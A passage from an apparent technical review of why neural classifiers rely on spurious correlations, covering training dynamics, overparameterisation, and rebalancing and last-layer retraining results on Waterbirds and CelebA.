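Whether least squares does so depends on how spread out the data is within each cluster. In Lim and colleagues' formula for the weight a linear network gives each cluster's direction, cluster sizes matter only if examples vary within the clusters. Suppose a majority cluster has 95% of the data and a minority cluster has 5%, both at distance 1 from zero. If the variance within clusters is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the majority's direction has ten times the influence. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83, so cluster sizes hardly matter. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small ReLU network separating four clusters in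 a plane, where changing the cluster sizes tilted the boundary only when the clusters were wide.

This result differs from the proof that equal margins remove the shortcut because the two make different assumptions about the core feature. In the data model of Puli and colleagues, the core feature has no noise, so least squares can fit every label exactly without the shortcut. Suppose instead that the core feature has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. On its own it would still give the right label in more than 99.9% of cases. But with ρ = 0.9 and plenty of data, the least-squares rule gives the shortcut a fifth of the core feature's influence, because the shortcut helps cancel some of the noise. The influence would be equal if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.67, when the core feature alone would still be about 93% accurate. Margin control can thus remove the part of the reliance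 that comes from memorising a small minority, but not the part that comes from reading the core feature imperfectly.

Lim and colleagues also trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA with log loss, squared error and SD. Its test accuracy was about 82% on Waterbirds and 95% on CelebA whichever loss they used. The Waterbirds network correctly labelled 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. These results are weaker evidence than the mathematics, because average accuracy can hide a change in the worst group, and because Lim and colleagues used one fixed penalty strength and learning rate, whereas Puli and colleagues tuned both for each method. The two sets of experiments are compatible if margin control reduces reliance on the spurious feature in well-tuned networks without eliminating it.

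### What extra parameters and penalties add

Memorising the minority requires spare capacity, so one possible cause of reliance on the shortcut is overparameterisation, in which a model has more parameters than training examples. Early results supported this. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) report in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that some of the researchers who created Waterbirds had shown that larger models did worse on the worst group when the training loss gave extra weight to minority groups. A large model can satisfy such a loss by memorising the minority examples and using the shortcut for the rest. It then has fewer examples to memorise than if it ignored the shortcut.

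The same work found that models trained by ERM did badly on the worst group whatever their size. Pham and colleagues ran a wider set of ERM tests, varying the width and depth of image and language networks, and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group. Among pretrained networks on Waterbirds, the 152-layer ResNet had about 18% less worst-group error than the 18-layer one. Larger networks trained from scratch showed no such improvement, so the gain may come from better pretrained features rather than size itself.

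Puli and colleagues' theorem also covers models with fewer parameters than examples, so a shortcut does not require overparameterisation in the usual sense. Their condition on d, the number of inputs, compares it with the size of the minority rather than the whole dataset. If ten of 1,000 training examples contradict the shortcut, a classifier with 300 weights has fewer weights than examples, but 30 weights for each minority example. In this account, the relevant measure is capacity per minority example, which an engineer can lower by shrinking the model or collecting more of those examples.

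Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, find another way that extra parameters can affect reliance on spurious features. They study models that predict a number by minimising squared error. The true value is a linear function of the core features plus noise, and the spurious features only correlate with the core ones. To measure reliance, they replace an input's core features with those of an unrelated example and check whether the output still varies with the original label.

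With more examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights, reliance on the spurious feature is zero on average, since least squares recovers the true weights apart from random error. Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² shifts some weight to a spurious feature that is correlated with the core feature. For example, if the two features have a correlation of 0.9 and the label equals the core feature, the core and spurious weights are 1 and 0 without a penalty, but 0.725 and 0.225 with λ = 0.1. This happens because the spurious feature can help predict the label, and two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. Reliance rises with the penalty at first, then falls towards zero as the penalty shrinks the whole output.

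Overparameterised models can behave as if they had such a penalty even when they have none. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network whose first layer is random and fixed, with many more units than there are examples. Its predictions approach those of linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

where d is the number of core features (and also of spurious ones), n is the number of examples, and the second fraction measures how nonlinear the network's activation function is. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, a common activation called tanh gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious features. A nearly linear activation gave about 0.005 and almost none, so the reliance does not come from the number of parameters alone. The formula also implies that doubling the number of examples halves the effective penalty,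 even if their proportions stay the same.

Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong explicit penalty sharply lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which fits this account. On CelebA, however, Puli and colleagues found that combining larger weight decay with a larger learning rate helped. A penalty can encourage a model to spread weight onto a correlated feature, but it can also stop some margins from growing far beyond others, so researchers have to measure its net effect on each task.

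Ordinary validation will not reveal that effect. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data, the penalty that minimises error on new examples from the training distribution lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising with the penalty. An engineer who tunes the penalty for average performance on such examples will therefore choose a model that uses the spurious features, because they reduce its error there.

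## How an early lead for the spurious feature arises and persists

Training would converge to the max-margin classifier if it ran forever. Engineers stop it after a finite number of updates, so the classifier they get also depends on what it learned first. A spurious feature can take the lead in the first update, even on data whose max-margin classifier ignores it.

### The first update

A simple example is a linear classifier that receives two numbers, $\beta_c y$ for the core feature and $\beta_s a$ for the spurious one. The label y and the attribute a are each +1 or −1, and they agree in a fraction α of the training examples. The positive constants $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ set the sizes of the two features. Both weights start at zero, so every output does too.

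At an output of zero, the log loss falls by half a unit for each unit of added margin, and this rate is the same for every example. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore moves each weight by η/2 times the average of y multiplied by that weight's input. For the core feature, y × $\beta_c y$ is always $\beta_c$. For the spurious feature, y × a is +1 in a fraction α of the examples and −1 in the rest, which averages to 2α − 1. The two weights move by

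$$\Delta w_c=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\beta_c,\qquad \Delta w_s=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$$

and the spurious weight moves further if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

The left side multiplies a measure of availability by a measure of imbalance in the data. If α is 0.5, the spurious feature gains nothing, however large it is. If the spurious feature is no larger than the core feature, it cannot get ahead even when it matches every label. An early lead therefore requires both a larger spurious feature and imbalanced data. Because the two factors are multiplied, the lead cannot be divided into a share caused by each.

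Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition of the same form for very wide networks. Their β is a feature's strength in the network's kernel, which for a linear classifier is the square of the feature's size. The size is squared because a larger input moves its weight further, and the classifier then multiplies that weight by the input. The table shows the first update when the spurious feature is twice the size of the core one. The last column gives the margin of a minority example, in units of the core feature's contribution.

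| α | 2α − 1 | Spurious weight ÷ core weight | Spurious ÷ core contribution to the output | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | −2.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |

The spurious feature dominates the output once α exceeds 0.625, although its weight is larger than the core feature's only when α exceeds 0.75. At α = 0.7, for example, the core feature has the larger weight, but the classifier still gets every minority example wrong.

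Fazla and Hashemi prove that, when the kernel condition holds, the expected loss on majority examples at first falls below log 2, the loss of a classifier that outputs zero, while the loss on minority examples rises above it. The first updates therefore make the model worse on the minority than it was before training. The proof assumes that separate sets of parameters process the core and spurious parts of the input, which is not guaranteed in real networks. A second version lets feature strengths vary between examples. In that version, the loss on a minority example rises only if its spurious feature is strong enough relative to its core feature, so the loss could fall from the start on a clearly visible gull in front of a blurred forest while it rises on other waterbirds on land.

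As a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds, its average output for pictures of landbirds on land settled much sooner when it was given only the background than when it was given only the bird.

### Unequal classes and early separation

The calculation above treats both labels alike, but in Waterbirds landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, cover unequal classes. (This is a different group from the one that wrote *Change is Hard*.) They study a two-layer network trained with squared error, which behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. In their data, each class has its own core feature and each background is a separate spurious feature. Early on, the contributions to the output grow in proportion to

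$$\text{core: }\;\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{spurious: }\;\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

where ‖v‖ is the size of a feature, $n_c$ is the number of examples in class c, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ count the examples with background s in that class and in the other one.

This formula can be applied to the Waterbirds counts if we assume that all features are equally large and ignore noise and the formula's smaller terms. The waterbird feature then pushes towards "waterbird" with a strength of 1,113, and the water background does so with 1,057 − 184 = 873. The landbird feature pushes towards "landbird" with 3,682, and the land background with 3,498 − 56 = 3,442. The model would therefore classify a landbird on water correctly (3,682 to 873) but mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird (3,442 to 1,113).

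The model does much worse on one minority group than on the other because far more training pictures have a land background than a water background. The correlation alone does not explain the gap, since the background agrees with the label for 95% of the birds in each class. If the classes were equal in size, with the same correlation and equally large features, the model would classify both minority groups correctly by a small margin. This explanation fits the 6.7% worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured after one pass of ordinary training, although they used a pretrained network and the background features may not be exactly as large as the bird features.

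The background pulls majority and minority examples in opposite directions, so their outputs distinguish them. Yang and colleagues prove that this separates nearly all examples early in training if the majority groups are much larger than the minority groups and the spurious feature is strong compared with the noise. They checked this with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits in which most examples of each digit shared a colour. Up to the second pass through the data, colour almost completely determined the output, and a clustering algorithm could find the minority groups from the outputs alone. They report similar results on Waterbirds.

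Several methods for finding minority examples without group labels depend on this separation. *Just Train Twice*, for example, uses the examples that a briefly trained first model misclassifies as a stand-in for the minority. The stand-in is imperfect, as one of Fazla and Hashemi's comparisons shows. They trained ordinary classifiers on a tenth of the data, chosen either at random or by a score called EL2N, which measures how far a partly trained model's predicted probabilities are from the label. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 62.2% with a random tenth, 88.1% with the highest-scoring tenth and 39.9% with the lowest-scoring tenth. The highest-scoring tenth evidently included many of the minority birds.

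On two other image datasets, the highest-scoring tenth did worse than a random tenth, with worst-group accuracy falling from 66.0% to 35.2% on MetaShift and from 51.1% to 28.5% on a version of UrbanCars. The score may have picked out images that were hard for another reason, such as an object that is difficult to recognise. It may also have selected so many minority examples that the correlation reversed. That could not happen on Waterbirds, because its 240 minority images can make up at most half of the selected tenth.

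The spurious feature's lead can also keep the core feature from being learned. Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as the spread of its noise divided by its size. They prove that, after the nearly linear stage, the core feature contributes at most about √2 × $R_s/R_c$ to the output on a majority example whose target output is 1, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the ratios for the spurious and core features. For example, if the spurious feature is the background, the core feature is the bird, and the background's ratio is a tenth of the bird's, the limit is about 0.14. The result requires classes of equal size and a minority whose share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

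### Why the lead fades slowly

If training continues, majority examples with large margins have little loss left to reduce, so they influence the updates less, and misclassified minority examples influence them more. This eventually corrects the errors, but it does much less to remove the reliance on the spurious feature that caused them.

Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause of this lingering reliance statistical skew, to distinguish it from geometric skew, in which the majority takes larger weights to fit than the minority does. They return to the dataset of four points, where both features have size 1 and the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious one. With very small steps and an exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which behaves much like the log loss, they solve for the weights exactly. If t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate,

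$$w_c+w_s=\ln(1+2\alpha t),\qquad w_c-w_s=\ln\big(1+2(1-\alpha)t\big)$$

The first expression is the majority's margin and the second is the minority's. The spurious weight is half their difference. It rises towards ½ ln(α/(1−α)), or 1.47 at α = 0.95, and never decreases. The spurious feature's influence fades only because the core weight keeps growing in proportion to ln t and outgrows the spurious weight. The table gives the spurious weight divided by the core weight.

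| α | First update | t = 10 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.95, halving the ratio that remains at t = 1,000 takes about 450 times as much additional training as was done up to that point. This is because the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially as margins grow, so the updates that would dilute the spurious weight become tiny soon after the classifier fits the data.

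The model never misclassifies any of the four points in this example, because the minority's margin is always positive. But it misclassifies a new minority example if the core feature's strength, as a fraction of its usual value, falls below the ratio in the table. At t = 1,000 and α = 0.95, for instance, the model labels a minority bird according to its background if the bird's core feature is below 24% of its usual strength.

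A larger spurious feature causes training errors as well. When it is twice the size of the core feature and α is 0.95, integrating the same equations for the exponential loss gives a minority margin that first falls to about −0.7 and turns positive only at about t = 7, or 7,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.001. After that the classifier is right on all four points, and its earlier reliance on the background can no longer be seen from the training accuracy.

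Nagarajan and colleagues extend the result to core features with many dimensions, provided that these features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority. The ratio of spurious to core contributions then falls as 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that grows with the correlation and is zero when α is 0.5. An earlier general theorem established that gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction at this slow rate. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the delay depends on the make-up of the data.

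They suggest weight decay as one remedy because it greatly speeds up the approach to the max-margin solution. But a very strong penalty preserves the early lead, because it keeps the weights so small that they stay close to the direction of the first update, where the ratio is 2α − 1. This may partly explain why a strong penalty hurt ERM so much on Waterbirds.

### Copying majority examples

In real data, a larger majority usually brings new and harder examples, so frequency and geometry change together. Nagarajan and colleagues separated them by duplicating images. They made two copies of each of 30,000 images from their two-label task with handwritten digits, and gave every copy an extra channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. The channel agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, so the two were uncorrelated in this control set of 60,000 images. They then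 repeated the agreeing images until there were ten for every disagreeing one, for a total of 330,000 images.

A repeated image adds no new constraint on the classifier. The duplicated and control datasets have the same set of rules that fit the data, the same max-margin solution and the same variety of digits in each group. But a fully connected network trained on the duplicated set did worse than one trained on the control set when the researchers changed the brightness of the extra channel or reversed its relation to the label. The duplicated set is larger and so gives more updates per pass, but this is an unlikely explanation because, by the theory above, extra updates should reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

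The second version of the experiment used a ResNet and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with coloured lines as the spurious feature. The researchers gave each of 5,000 photographs all ten line patterns in turn, so that one image in ten had the pattern that matched its class. Duplicating the matching images raised this share to about nine in ten, and again the network became less robust. The network trained on the control set was not fully robust either, even though its lines carried no information about the class. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to how neural networks learn.

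A shortage of minority examples cannot explain the difference, because each dataset had the same number of minority images. The model's preferences cannot explain it on their own either, because the network, the features and the loss were the same. The datasets differed in the minority's share of each update.

### A core feature that is harder to learn

In all of these calculations, a linear function of the input can express the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyzes the training of a nonlinear network when no linear function can express the core feature. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is an XOR. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. Those examples are the minority,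 so λ = 1 − α. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random noise.

The first two numbers are useful only together, while the third is useful immediately. The network has one hidden layer, where each unit applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs and an output weight scales the result. All weights start small and random, training changes both layers at once, and every update uses a fresh batch of examples.

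The first phase lasts only on the order of $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\eta$ updates. During it, each unit's weight on the third number takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. A unit that pushes the prediction toward +1 therefore comes to respond more when the third number is +1. Weights that started with the opposite sign shrink to zero and then change sign.

Once the signs agree, the two layers reinforce each other. A larger output weight speeds up the growth of the spurious weight, and the reverse. The spurious weight now grows exponentially, by an amount per update of roughly

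$$\eta\,\big(|w_{sp}|+\theta\big)$$

where θ is the size of the initial weights. The part of the weights that points in the right direction for the XOR also grows exponentially at this stage, but the constant term that starts it off is smaller by a factor of about √d. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100. After only about log log d/η updates, the network's answer on almost every input is the sign of the third number. Majority margins are then positive, and minority margins are about equally large but negative.

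Most of training takes place in the next phase, in which the spurious feature suppresses the core one in two ways. First, nearly all the examples from which the network could learn the XOR belong to the majority, and the majority's large margins make the gradients from its examples shrink exponentially. Second, a ReLU unit learns the XOR from inputs close to the point where it switches on, because those are the only inputs for which the first two numbers determine whether it responds. A large weight on the third number moves most inputs away from that point. The spurious weight keeps growing, but more slowly than before.

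The main theorem concerns the network after roughly log d/η updates, enough for the same kind of network to learn the XOR if the third number were random. As d grows, accuracy on the majority tends to 1 and accuracy on the minority tends to 0, which is the minority accuracy of a rule that reads only the third number.

The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share must approach zero as the inputs get longer. The number of minority examples can still grow without limit, because every training batch contains more than d examples. As in the duplication experiment, the failure depends on the minority's size relative to the majority, not on its absolute number of examples. The theorem describes the network only up to a certain number of updates, so it does not show that the core feature stays suppressed forever.

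### When the minority's share stays fixed

The evidence for a fixed λ is preliminary. The spurious weight stops growing when the majority and minority pull on it equally, which happens at an average margin of ln((1−λ)/λ), or 2.9 for a minority of 5%. If the weight overshoots this point, it starts to shrink and the suppression weakens. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the spurious weights rose and then fell when λ was large enough, and several units began to learn the XOR around the 500th update. With large λ, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

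The networks in these runs retained the spurious feature. Their units split into two sets, one with large weights for the XOR and the other with large weights on the third number. A network can therefore be accurate on every group and still contain the shortcut, which could affect the output if the third number becomes larger or the XOR becomes harder to read.

A simplified calculation for a single unit shows how strongly the delay depends on λ. Suppose the spurious weight has reached its balance point and the core weight is still small. The core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

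$$R=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

If the core weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the spurious weight at a training time (updates multiplied by the learning rate) of about 18 for a minority of 5%, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%. After a training time of 50, the network would therefore have learned the core feature at 5% but not at 1%. Longer training on the same distribution would be enough at 1%, but someone who stopped at 50 might conclude that 1% was too little data to learn the feature from. The calculation leaves out interactions between units, and there is not yet a full proof for fixed λ.

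### The favoured group can change

Other differences between groups, besides the spurious feature's lead, also change over training. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues study a linear classifier trained with squared error on two groups. Each group is a cloud of points with its own centre, spread and rule for the label. When the inputs have many dimensions, equations describe the whole course of training exactly.

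In the first case, both groups have the same rule, size and spread, so group membership is only a spurious cue, though it classifies 90% of the examples correctly. If v is the squared distance of each group's centre from zero and Δ is the variance within each group, the classifier learns the cue on a timescale of 1/(η(v+Δ)) and the true rule on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ). With v = 16 and Δ = 0.1, it learns the cue 161 times faster than the rule. The classifier aligns almost completely with the cue before turning towards the true rule.

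Here the early lead is temporary, whereas Nagarajan and colleagues, using a different loss, found that it fades slowly, at a logarithmic rate. Squared error penalises outputs that are too large as well as those that are too small, so it keeps correcting the weights even after every example is classified correctly. How long a lead persists therefore depends partly on the loss. Squared error does not guarantee a good end point, though, since Lim and colleagues showed that least squares can itself favour a majority's feature when examples vary widely within clusters.

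The groups can also differ in spread and size. If both groups are centred at zero and have similar labelling rules, the classifier at first improves faster on the group with the larger spread, regardless of group size. In the long run, with a small learning rate, it favours the group with the larger product of population share and standard deviation. If that is not the group with the larger spread, the two loss curves cross.

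Jain and colleagues reproduced the crossing with a small ReLU network trained to detect whether a handwritten digit was rotated. One group (digits 0 to 4 or 5 to 9) made up 10% of the data but had five times the pixel amplitude of the other. Multiplying each group's share of the data by its relative amplitude gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for the small group and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the large one. As the rule predicts, the network did better on the small group early in training and on the large group at the end.

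A spurious correlation adds an earlier phase. In one worked case, the first group has 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, and the second has 25% and a variance of 0.5. The correlation initially favours the first group. The second group then gains the advantage because of its larger variance, and the first finally regains it because of its size. A researcher could therefore report opposite biases from the same run, depending on when they compared the groups.

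In experiments with CIFAR-10 photographs, where brightness stood in for spread and the labels within each group were balanced, changing the groups' shares of the data barely affected the loss curves until near the end of training. Under those conditions, a gap between groups in a model that stopped training early is weak evidence of which group the dataset under-represents. The gap could come from the brightness of the pictures, and further training could reverse it without any change to the data.

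## What rebalancing the data repairs and what it leaves

Engineers mostly rebalance data because they want a better model, but their results also serve as experiments on the cause of a failure.

### Three ways to balance groups

Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, 224 in all, or 4.7% of the training set. Reweighting keeps every image but gives each group the same total weight, either by scaling the loss or by drawing from the small groups more often. A waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

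Group DRO also keeps every image, but it changes the weights during training. If $n_g$ is the size of group g and $q_g$ its weight, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1, the method looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g} q_g\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Reweighting four groups means fixing every $q_g$ at 1/4. Group DRO instead shifts weight towards whichever group currently has the highest average loss.

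Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods with versions that balance only the classes, which requires no group labels in training. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and chose the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out images that had group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

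| Training | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Subsampling classes | no | 82.4% | 79.9% |
| Reweighting classes | no | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Subsampling groups | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Reweighting groups | yes | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% |

The three methods that balance groups perform too similarly to rank, given the variation between runs. Subsampling is the most informative about the cause. A network trained on 224 images did better on its worst group than one trained on all 4,795, though discarding images cannot add information about waterbirds on land. The 56 images of waterbirds on land were therefore enough for a network pretrained on other photographs to reach 89% accuracy on its worst group. The network trained on the full set did worse because of those images'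 share of the data, or something that depends on that share.

In the 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM at standard settings had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues used the same images and the same kind of loss, and gained 25 and 39 points mainly by tuning the settings and the stopping point for the worst group. When they chose models by average accuracy, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets. Subsampling groups adds only 3.6 points on Waterbirds and 5.9 on CelebA over well-tuned ERM, so comparing balancing with untuned ERM can make gains from tuning look like gains from balancing.

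Balancing the classes did less, because it leaves the correlation in place. In CelebA, the odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for a woman as for a man. Discarding non-blond people at random raises both odds by the same factor, so their ratio stays at about 15. The corresponding ratio in Waterbirds is about 360, and class balancing doesn't change it either. Group balancing reduces both ratios to 1.

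Class balancing changes the sizes of the groups, and whether this helps depends on which class contains the smallest ones. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that subsampling classes lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and raised it on CelebA. On Waterbirds, subsampling discards about 70% of the landbirds, which cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. On CelebA, the rare group is blond men, who belong to the rarer class, so subsampling keeps all of them and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

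### When the network can fit every example

Reweighting groups matters less when a network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, because it then nearly minimises the average, reweighted and worst-group losses all at once. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on CelebA in 2019. At standard settings, ERM and group DRO both fitted the training set almost perfectly, and both scored 41.1% on the worst test group. With a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. On Waterbirds, group DRO kept some advantage even at standard settings (76.9% to 60.0%), so the two methods don't always give the same results in practice.

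For linear classifiers, reweighting, like duplicating images, does not change the max-margin classifier that training approaches. Subsampling can change it, because the classifier no longer has to give the deleted examples a margin. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. Without early stopping and strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling.

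Network size has a similar effect. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained a small ResNet at increasing widths on CelebA with reweighted groups. The narrowest version misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest versions made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing. This fits the earlier point that a large network can minimise a reweighted loss by memorising the minority examples.

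Reweighted sampling makes memorisation easy. If all four CelebA groups are sampled equally often, one pass through the data shows the network each blond man about 29 times, but fewer than half of the non-blond people even once. LaBonte and colleagues report that when they reweighted the classes, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training on CelebA and CivilComments. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a Georgia Tech master's thesis, reports the same collapse when the groups themselves are reweighted. If reweighting fails, that is therefore poor evidence that the original proportions were harmless, since the network may have memorised the training examples.

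### Why discarding data can help

Throwing away training data can, surprisingly, improve a classifier's accuracy on its worst-performing group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains this for max-margin classifiers using extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample.

Take a single number per example and two classes whose values follow the same bell curve around −μ and +μ. The best boundary is at zero. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. A larger sample usually has a more extreme maximum, so the larger class reaches further towards the middle and pushes the boundary into the smaller class's territory. If p and m are the sizes of the larger and smaller class, the shift is about

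$$\tfrac12\,\big[U(p)-U(m)\big]$$

where U(t) is the distance above the mean that one draw in t exceeds. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, U(10,000) is 3.72 and U(100) is 2.33, so the boundary moves by about 0.7. With μ = 4, this makes errors on the smaller class about 15 times as common as they would be with the boundary at zero. Cutting the larger class to 100 examples removes the shift, apart from random error.

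When the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, the extreme examples of the large groups tilt the boundary instead of shifting it. Subsampling the groups removes the tilt. None of this happens if the values are spread evenly over a fixed range, because the extremes of 100 draws and of 10,000 both lie close to the ends of the range. Discarding data then makes no difference. Nagarajan and colleagues had suspected that large groups distort the classifier because they contain more of the rare, difficult examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a version of this and show that it depends on the tails of the distribution.

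It is less clear how much of the benefit in real networks comes from extreme examples. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fitted linear classifiers to the features of trained networks and found that the classifiers were still some distance from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. On Waterbirds, the smallest margin in a group was only weakly correlated with test accuracy on that group (below 0.3, from three runs). Subsampling also lowers the majority's share of every update, which affects training from the first step, even without extreme examples.

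### Refitting only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is usually linear and assigns weights to the features that the earlier layers compute. A network can therefore misclassify waterbirds on land either because the features do not describe the bird well enough or because the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network that relies on a spurious feature has failed to learn the core feature or has learned it but underuses it. They trained a network by ERM on the unbalanced data, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on a small set with equal-sized groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points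 on each. The frozen features had not changed, so they must already have contained enough information about the bird or the hair, which the original network underused.

A second experiment supports this without refitting. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background, so it saw no minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the scenery in those images with plain grey, it rose to 94%, almost as high as for a network trained on images with grey backgrounds.

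These networks started from ImageNet features, which already distinguish many kinds of animal. To test the method without pretraining, the researchers trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit on top as the spurious feature. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was zero. Refitting the last layer still recovered high accuracy if the lower picture showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit matched in only 99% or 95% of images, refitting came close to the best achievable accuracy for cars and trucks too. A small share of counterexamples had therefore improved the features themselves, even where the network made little use of those features in its own predictions.

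If refitting the last layer succeeds, the fault was in that layer, but its cause is still unknown. The layer could overweight the background because doing so gives the right answer on 95% of the training images, because the background is easier to extract, or both. Success also doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature from training on the task. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour and shape from untrained networks, so the result should be compared with that of the same network before training on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a check of this kind for the stacked pictures. Failed refitting is also ambiguous, since a feature can be present in a form that no linear layer can read.

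Refitting only the last layer also has limits. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

In the main experiments, the new last layer learned from validation images that the network had not trained on, so it had both fresh minority examples and equal groups. To separate the two effects, Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, independently in the first training set and in the refitting set, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. Fresh images alone did not help. Refitting clearly beat ERM only when the refitting set was more balanced than the original one, and a less balanced refitting set made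 results worse. This is good evidence that the proportions of the data strongly affect how a last layer weights its features.

Hill and colleagues argue that some earlier methods that seemed to succeed without group labels balanced the groups indirectly. One of these methods, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to held-out examples on which the first network did poorly, and these tend to come from minority groups.

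Class imbalance affects how much refitting appears to achieve. Zhang, who worked on both Georgia Tech papers in the thesis, reports that ERM with the best class balancing for each dataset matches class-balanced refitting. Refitting looks much better when the first stage balanced the classes poorly, because it can undo most of the damage. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal, Hill and colleagues found that ERM beat every version of refitting that did not balance the groups. A large gain from refitting may therefore come more from correcting poor class balancing in the first stage than from reducing reliance on a spurious feature.

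Zhang also reports that, even after the classes were balanced, the features of minority examples almost always varied more along their main direction than those of majority examples in the same class. In one CivilComments group, they varied more than 1.5 times as much. More widely scattered features are harder for a single linear layer to classify.

### Results by kind of shift

Waterbirds and CelebA both combine a strong spurious correlation with unequal classes, so remedies that target those two faults have an advantage on them. Yang and colleagues, whose formula separates the kinds of imbalance, trained more than 10,000 models to test 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In their main comparison the algorithms had no attribute labels, so those designed to balance groups balanced classes instead. The researchers also balanced the data separately for the features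 and for the last layer. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, averaged over the datasets in which each kind of shift dominates.

| Dominant shift | Balancing while learning features | Balancing the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
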